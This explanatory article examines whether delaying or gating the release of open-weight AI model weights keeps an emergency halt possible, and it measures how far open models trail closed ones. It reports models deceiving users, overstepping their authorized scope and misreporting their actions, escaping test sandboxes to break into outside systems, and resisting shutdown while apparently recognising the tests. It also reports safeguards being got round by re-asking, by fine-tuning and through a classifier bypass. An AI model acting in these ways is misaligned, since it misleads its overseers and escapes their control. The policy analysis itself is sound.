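# Delayed and threshold-gated release of open-weight AI models, and whether it keeps an emergency halt possible

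## Why publishing a model's weights ends the power to halt it

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and then run or modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a hosted service, such as a chat website or an API. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can shut down the service, but once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded. Some developers and policy writers therefore propose publishing weights only after a delay, or only under set conditions, so that a danger can be noticed while the developer is still able to shut the model down.

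"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, divides an advanced model into its training data, code and weights. Many "open" releases contain only the weights, according to the report, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check how the developer made it. The missing parts hardly matter for a halt, though, because running the model requires only the weights and software that can load them.

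A halt means stopping all running copies of a model in an emergency, or all running copies of every model with a given capability. A closed model runs in only a few places: the developer's own servers and those of any cloud company that runs it on the developer's behalf. A pause in training differs from a halt because it does not by itself stop finished models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) records one such pause, in August 2026, which shows that a developer can stop work on its own machines when it wants to.

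### What a developer can do with a hosted model

When someone uses a hosted model, the developer's servers receive the request, run the weights on it, and send back the answer. The developer can act against misuse because every request passes through its servers. It can log requests and look for suspicious patterns. It can screen requests and answers for forbidden material with a program called a classifier, and improve the classifier when someone finds a way around it. It can also close a user's account or, as a last resort, take the model offline for everyone.

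Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes model release as a spectrum, from systems that never leave the company to full publication of weights, data and code. Most steps along the spectrum are matters of degree, but Zhang draws one hard line at the point where the public can download the weights. After that point, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down on copies that other people hold.

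The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, came to the same view in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI says closed developers can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, AISI writes, "these options are lost permanently".

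The developer first loses the ability to monitor use, because a downloaded model runs on someone else's machine and requests to it never reach the developer. For example, AISI did not use the developers' services to run the two open-weight models it tested on simulated cyberattacks, so the developers had no traffic to monitor.

A model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so every copy includes it, unlike classifiers, which stay on the server. But this training is weak protection. AISI found that V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. People who hold the weights can also remove the refusal training altogether by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). The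 developer can publish a corrected version, but the old file still works as well as before, and people who prefer it will keep using it.

A developer cannot ban users of an open-weight model, because they don't need accounts to run it. Instead, the developer has a licence, a set of legal terms attached to the download. Özcan and colleagues consider licences a weak control, citing the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly forbade. Even an enforceable licence works only against a known person after a violation, while an emergency halt requires stopping machines whose owners may be unknown.

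A developer that wants to withdraw a model can delete the weights from its own download page and ask Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, to do the same. This stops new downloads from those two places, but people who already have copies can pass them on indefinitely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models from which somebody has deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. A full halt would also require stopping the use of these modified versions.

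Developers give up this control knowingly. AISI counts dependability among the benefits of open-weight models, because no provider can change or retire them. A company that builds a product on published weights knows that nobody can take them away next year. The same permanence rules out an emergency halt, so no licence or release procedure can preserve that assurance and also keep a halt possible.

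### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI used its power to halt a model, which it would have lost by publishing the weights. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the launch. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

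Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it reported its actions properly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier the same month, especially in handling tasks without human help. Overstepping and misreporting can do the most damage in those tasks because nobody is supervising the model.

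Suppose OpenAI had missed the problem and launched the model as a hosted service, and users had discovered the deception in November. OpenAI could still have withdrawn the model, though some harm would already have happened and customers would have complained. If OpenAI had instead published the weights in October, it would have responded to the November discovery with a warning and perhaps a revised model, but holders of existing copies could have kept running them for as long as they liked. A developer can hold back a closed model before launch or at any time afterward, but it can hold back weights only until it publishes them.

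This forces developers to rely heavily on tests run before release, and those tests are not good enough. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI's tests did catch the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody knows how many similar faults such tests miss. If the model is hosted, the developer has a second chance to find them after release.

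The case is a limited example because cancelling a launch is less than a halt. OpenAI kept the weights, and its staff could go on running them. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. The example is also limited because one developer's restraint covers only its own models. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company can freely publish a model of a kind that another company considers too dangerous to release.

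### What control over hardware leaves

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can no longer halt the model's use. Governments keep some power to halt the largest open-weight models, because these are too big for ordinary computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, around thirty times what a high-end consumer graphics card holds. Compression reduces this somewhat, but most people who want to use such a model at a useful speed still rent it from a hosting company that runs it in a data centre, and a government can order the hosting companies on its territory to stop running it.

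Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that one long simulated attack on a computer network, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), would cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So the hardware requirement keeps few people from using a large open-weight model, but it does concentrate much of the use in places that an official order could reach.

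States could extend that reach. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI chips to uranium, the physical input that gave governments some control over nuclear technology. They want states to track high-end chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the chips. Their aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states rather than to stop a particular model, and knowing where a chip is does not reveal which model it is running. But a government with such a register would at least know which sites to check.

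Even then, the result would fall short of a halt, because the files survive on disks. A host who stops can start again once the order lapses, or sell the hardware to someone in a country that never gave the order. The authorities would have to keep up the pressure for as long as the danger lasted. Smaller models escape this kind of control almost entirely. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others. The small ones run on a laptop, so if one turned out to have a dangerous ability, the authorities would have no list of hosts to contact.

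### Three rules for holding weights back

Three kinds of proposals aim to keep a model haltable for a while. A fixed delay lets a developer publish weights only after a set time has passed since a stated event, such as the model's hosted launch. For instance, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced a date for the weights of its Kimi K3 model in advance. A relative rule allows publication depending on how the model compares with existing ones, for example only if it trails the best of them. A fixed threshold bars publication above a stated level of dangerous capability, regardless of what other models can do.

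Developers of closed models already use thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a hosted model, monitoring and classifiers can achieve much of that reduction, so a "High" rating may delay the launch without preventing it. Publishing the weights removes those safeguards, which brings the same threshold much closer to a ban on release.

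So far, developers decide which of these rules to adopt, if any. Özcan and colleagues complain that release decisions rest solely on developers' own judgment, without shared standards. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting the publication of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but according to Zhang they have no clear mechanism for acting on this.

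### Time to halt and time to prepare

People who favour delaying release often say that it "buys time". They may mean time to stop the model or time for everyone else to prepare for its spread. A rule can provide plenty of one and very little of the other.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for cyber defenders, who can use the most capable closed systems to protect their networks before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In biology, the equivalent preparation includes stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Özcan and colleagues recommend.

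Defensive preparation accumulates during a delay. A software flaw repaired in March is still repaired when the weights come out in September, and repairing half the flaws is better than repairing none. But a longer delay does not extend the developer's power to halt the model past publication. The developer has that power in full while the weights are only on its own servers, and loses it on the day it publishes them. Preparing defenses can even conflict with halting the model, because defenders who use a closed model to find flaws would lose access to it in a halt, along with everyone else.

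Software repairs and screening help against people who misuse a model in ways that experts can foresee. They help much less against a danger nobody foresaw, or against a model that itself deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing. Against those dangers, a waiting period is useful mainly because someone might notice the problem in time and switch the model off. A year's delay gives defenders time to repair software, but it allows for a halt only if someone is watching the model and has the authority to stop it.

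The lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match the earliest closed model of equal measured capability. The haltable window runs from a capability's first appearance in a closed model to its first appearance in weights outside the control of those who could halt it. The two can differ by months, partly because of which models researchers count as the frontier, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time. AISI compares release dates, so its frontier leaves out models that a company has built but not released. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, existed in September 2026 but had no release date. It never appears in a count of released models, yet the haltable window had already opened for anything it could do that no earlier model could. The window can also close early if someone steals the weights before any developer decides to publish.

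## How much time a halt needs

The window in which a halt is possible, of length W, runs from the capability's first appearance in a closed model until the developer publishes the weights, someone leaks or steals them, or a rival publishes an equal model, whichever comes first. The developer controls only its own publication date, so promising a long delay does not guarantee a long window.

A halt also takes time. First somebody has to recognise the danger (detection time). Then somebody with authority has to order a stop (decision time), and people have to shut down every running copy (execution time). A halt succeeds only if:

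W > detection time + decision time + execution time

In a hypothetical case, a developer launches a closed model in January with a capability that no earlier model had, and promises to wait 12 months before publishing the weights. In May, a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, which cuts W from 12 months to 4. If detection takes 3 months, the decision 1 month and execution half a month, the halt needs 4.5 months and comes two weeks too late. Without the rival, it would have succeeded with 7.5 months to spare. A longer promised delay from the first developer would not have helped, but making the decision in a week would have let the halt finish just before the rival published.

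An off switch must be used in time, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that it also works only if people can trace the dangerous activity to machines they can reach, and can interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Even a timely halt could fail if, for example, an essential service depended on the model.

### When the clock starts

The example starts the window at launch, but developers usually run a model internally for a while first. That period counts towards W, but it helps only if someone is looking for the danger.

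Suppose the developer in the example had used the model internally for 3 months before the January launch, making W 7 months. If staff look for dangers from the first day, detection still takes 3 months, the halt still needs 4.5 months in total, and it succeeds with 2.5 months to spare. If nobody looks until the launch, the 3 extra months lengthen detection as much as they lengthen W. Detection then takes 6 months, the halt needs 7.5, and it is again two weeks late.

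*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests that should have had no internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents had therefore gone undetected for roughly three months, even though the search took about a day. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

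### How long detection takes

Evaluations of open-weight models give some idea of how long outsiders need to assess them. DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro 0813 on August 13, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). On November 25, 104 days later, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. It found that the model often resisted shutdown when it ran without external guardrails.

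Concordia must have had the result before it published, so the finding took at most 104 days. The finding is also uncertain, because Concordia saw frequent signs that the model recognised shutdown tests as tests, and it advises care in interpreting them. Even a much quicker result would have come too late for a halt, because DeepSeek had already released the model.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier, and Concordia found that the August version's dangerous capabilities were still below those of the best closed models. This lag had already given researchers a chance to study closed models that were at least as capable. Such study can show what a given level of capability makes possible, but it is much less useful for finding a fault like shutdown resistance, which may come from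 the way a developer trained one particular model. The useful time for finding that kind of fault is between the model's first appearance and the publication of its weights, and an open-weight model that goes straight to the public leaves almost none.

Testers can work faster than Concordia's dates suggest. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, released on October 17. Within ten days, the Beijing group Fangcun AI had run 34 evaluations and reported a similar problem with shutdown. But use spread faster than testing. Fangcun said that in the week after its release, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there.

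Both groups were looking for a danger that researchers already knew about. Nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so the first sign of one may be an accident.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had such an accident. Meta began offering this closed model to outside developers on July 9, 2026 (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Twenty-seven days later, on August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a security evaluation. Meta did not name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Meta's testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left an internet connection open.

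The 27 days run from launch to public disclosure, so they don't measure how long detection took. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the incident happened during testing, before deployment. If that is right, more than 27 days passed between the break-in and the disclosure, but Meta may have known about it for much of that time. In an August 7 letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped account from the model's first unauthorised action to its detection and containment, and whether Meta's staff had been monitoring the tests in real time.

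Meta still held the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 in August, so it could have withdrawn the model. MacCarthy reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If it does, it will not be able to withdraw that model.

All these intervals probably make detection look faster than it is, because they include only dangers that someone found. A fault that has gone unnoticed in a model for a year does not appear in the record.

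### How long the decision takes

People can see a warning and still decide not to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Axios reports that an OpenAI team had seen models reach the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of testing. The on-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

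OpenAI blocked the evaluation on July 20, 23 days after that alert and about a week after the break-in. The company had much of the relevant information in June, but according to its technical report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped its significance by early July. Faster detection would have helped little here without a better way to get warnings to people who could act on them.

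The US government decided much faster in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, with classifiers that blocked access to its most dangerous abilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government therefore learned of the problem and acted on it within three days of the launch.

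That speed came partly from acting on little evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after training a classifier to block the bypass. A government that required firmer proof would make fewer mistakes of this kind, if this was one, but it would need more time to order a halt.

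Perez, a law professor, illustrates the same trade-off with an escalator's stop button. Anyone may press it, and doing so takes a second. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He later died. A needless stop can also injure people. The decision is harder with AI because the hazard is less visible and it is often unclear who may order a halt.

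Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven included binding requirements to stop a system. A US executive order on frontier AI, signed a week before the Fable directive, does not specify who may order a halt, so the government relied on export controls. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that harm alone often does not lead to a stop.

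Research on emergency shutdowns covers what governments would need more than how quickly they would act. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that governments may not become concerned enough to plan a halt until after an emergency. The decision would then come after the harm, even if somebody had detected the danger early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a suitable emergency plan for AI companies and the US government as an open research question. The June order shows that a government can decide within days when it already has a legal tool and a company willing to comply, but it is weak evidence about an emergency that involves several companies or a foreign government.

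### How long execution takes

A halt can take effect quickly when a model runs only on known servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that remain inside data centres, and the Fable case supports this. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Soon after midnight, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company was disabling both models for all users. Perez cites an Axios report that the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes. The company could therefore cut off, within hours, a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

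A full halt requires stopping every copy of a model, not just cutting off customers. OpenAI had to do something closer to this in July, when it shut down the family of internal models behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The alert that started its response came on July 19. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with those models was shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found another saved version from the same family still running and shut that down too. Reaching the last known copy took ten days from the alert, even though every copy was on systems that OpenAI controlled.

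The slow cases are close to the invented figures in the example. Anthropic took roughly three months to detect its incidents. OpenAI took 23 days to reverse its June decision, then up to ten days to find every copy. These add up to a little over four months, which is too long for a 4-month window but well within an 8-month one. The sum is crude because it combines separate incidents at two companies, and each company was dealing only with its own models.

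### Halting one model and halting a capability

When the government stopped two models in June, the capability that worried it may have remained available elsewhere. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. If so, anyone who wanted that capability could have switched to another service the same evening.

For some dangers, stopping one model is enough. When OpenAI found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, it had reason to hold back that model, but other companies did not need to withdraw theirs. If the danger is what a user can do with a model's ability, such as designing a dangerous pathogen, a halt would have to cover every model with that ability, including models that companies have built but not released.

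A halt on a capability is slower at each stage. Someone has to test every candidate model, and each company or government involved has to agree to stop. Execution lasts until the slowest of them has finished, and a single refusal can defeat the halt. The window closes as soon as any one of them publishes. In the example, if the rival had finished training its model by March, a halt ordered then would have had to include the rival, because stopping only the first developer's model would not have prevented the May publication.

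### The power to cancel or extend a delay

A waiting period keeps a halt possible only if someone has the power to cancel the release when a danger is found. Suppose a developer promises to publish the weights in month 12 and has no procedure for changing that decision. If it finds a serious danger in month 3, it can shut down its hosted service, but the weights will still go out on schedule.

They also need the power to extend the delay, because the evidence may be incomplete when the deadline arrives. Concordia's report appeared 104 days after DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813. If DeepSeek had launched the model only as a hosted service that day and held back the weights for 90 days, the weights would still have come out two weeks before the report. A rule that tied publication to the end of the evaluation would have prevented this. Even then, DeepSeek might have needed more time for further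 tests to address Concordia's doubts about test awareness.

DeepSeek has since added a point at which it can cancel a release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy from December 3, 2026 that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for publishing its weights. According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek also says it will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Separate approvals alone do not create a waiting period, since a company could grant both on the same day, but a successful hosted launch no longer settles whether DeepSeek will publish the weights.

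A developer that can cancel a release must also be willing to do so under commercial pressure. Moonshot announced the release date for Kimi K3's weights in advance, and customers who plan around such a date will object if it slips. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, so companies can withstand this pressure at least some of the time. Developers have also stopped work for safety reasons. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July.

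Even a developer that is free to cancel its release can change only its own release date. In the example, the first developer could find the danger in April and permanently withhold its weights, but the rival would still publish in May.

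## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The hypothetical rival published its weights four months after the first developer's launch, and real open-weight models have taken about as long to catch up. Most measurements put them two to seven months behind the best released closed models. The estimate depends on which tests the researchers chose and how they decided that one model had caught up with another.

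### Computing a lag from one pair of models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts releases from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4, 2026. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, so the lag was 64 days.

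Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same pair, which was the lag on December 3, after another 29 days without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure matters for a halt, because anyone could download a model of that level from November 4. K3.1 Pro also made some lower levels of ability downloadable for the first time. Closed models had reached those levels before September, so 64 days is the shortest window that this release closed.

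By the same count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 130 days in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 trailed by 95 days and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

### Averages across many models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

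Using a slightly different calculation, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked back to the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch replaced this generous test with a requirement that the open-weight model's estimated score be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

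The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown. The 90 percent confidence interval for the earlier average ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later average.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from a different kind of data. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up within a year. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and Epoch's averages don't show the gap narrowing.

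### The AISI cyber study

A halt would probably concern a particular danger rather than general ability. AISI's July 2026 study measured the lag for one such danger, cyberattacks. AISI tested two candidates for the strongest open-weight model in this field: GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out in April.

AISI's main test used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. Eighteen suited a person with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 called for roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. AISI has 96 tasks but used these 70 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.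 AISI then found the closed models with the most similar success rates and counted the time between release dates.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to combine many skills over a long operation. The network it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not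 at the cyber frontier even at release.

Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag in cyber appears to have shortened. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which lagged by at least seven months on the simulated network.

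AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company.

Other limits of AISI's tests suggest that the open-weight models could do better than they did. AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, even though V4-Pro costs less to run than Opus 4.5. Judging by AISI's costs for tasks that both models solved every time, an attacker could make more than forty attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

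All the closed models in these matched pairs came out before the large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker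 run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

On the other test, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

These scores can't be converted into a lag in months without knowing when a closed model first scored as well as Kimi K3. The evaluation was also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. Still, Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the model would have learned little about hacking,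 because Anthropic's classifiers block answers on that subject.

Open-weight models soon gained the ability that Kimi K3 lacked. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. On September 29, just under six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities twelve days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar lag for GLM-5.3 using a cyber version of Epoch's index.

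In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on June 9. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. That may help explain why K3.1 Pro was five months behind on cyber but only two months behind on Raschka's general index, though it did not keep the model below the level of Mythos 5.

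### Why the answers differ

Estimates of the lag can differ widely for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability, but similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis index and matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, released in March. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, released in April, and that of Opus 4.8.

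| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

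Some of the spread comes from real differences between skills. According to Mozilla, open-weight models do very well at building websites but trail in professional knowledge work and in finding information scattered through very long documents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of furniture assembly.

Another cause is tuning to public tests. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into the training data, and the model's score then rises faster than its underlying ability. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. PortBench may be harder,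 so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models also took longer to match closed models' scores on private tests (roughly 8 to 10 months) than on public ones (roughly 4 to 6 months).

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 was tuned to benchmarks, because Clark finds the model brittle. Clark also reads the longer lag on simulated networks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores imply.

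Another problem is that a benchmark cannot show a lag if it is so easy that nearly every model gets nearly every question right. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent on a set of high-school competition problems and Mythos Preview scored 95 percent, although Mythos Preview was far ahead on harder tests.

The measured lag also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. It also switched off the external safeguards on the closed models so that refusals would not lower their scores. According to Mozilla, Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards in place, as customers receive them. This can make a closed model look weaker than it is and the lag look shorter.

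### The public frontier and the internal frontier

All these measurements track the public frontier. They count the lag from the date a closed model becomes known outside its developer, usually the date customers can use it. The internal frontier, which also includes unreleased models, is always at least as advanced. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its four-month average may be too short.

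The full lag is the measured lag plus the time the capability existed inside a company before release. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before launching it, and no other company had an equal model sooner, the full lag to Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about four months instead of two. Outsiders cannot calculate the full lag because developers seldom publish when an internal model first showed an ability.

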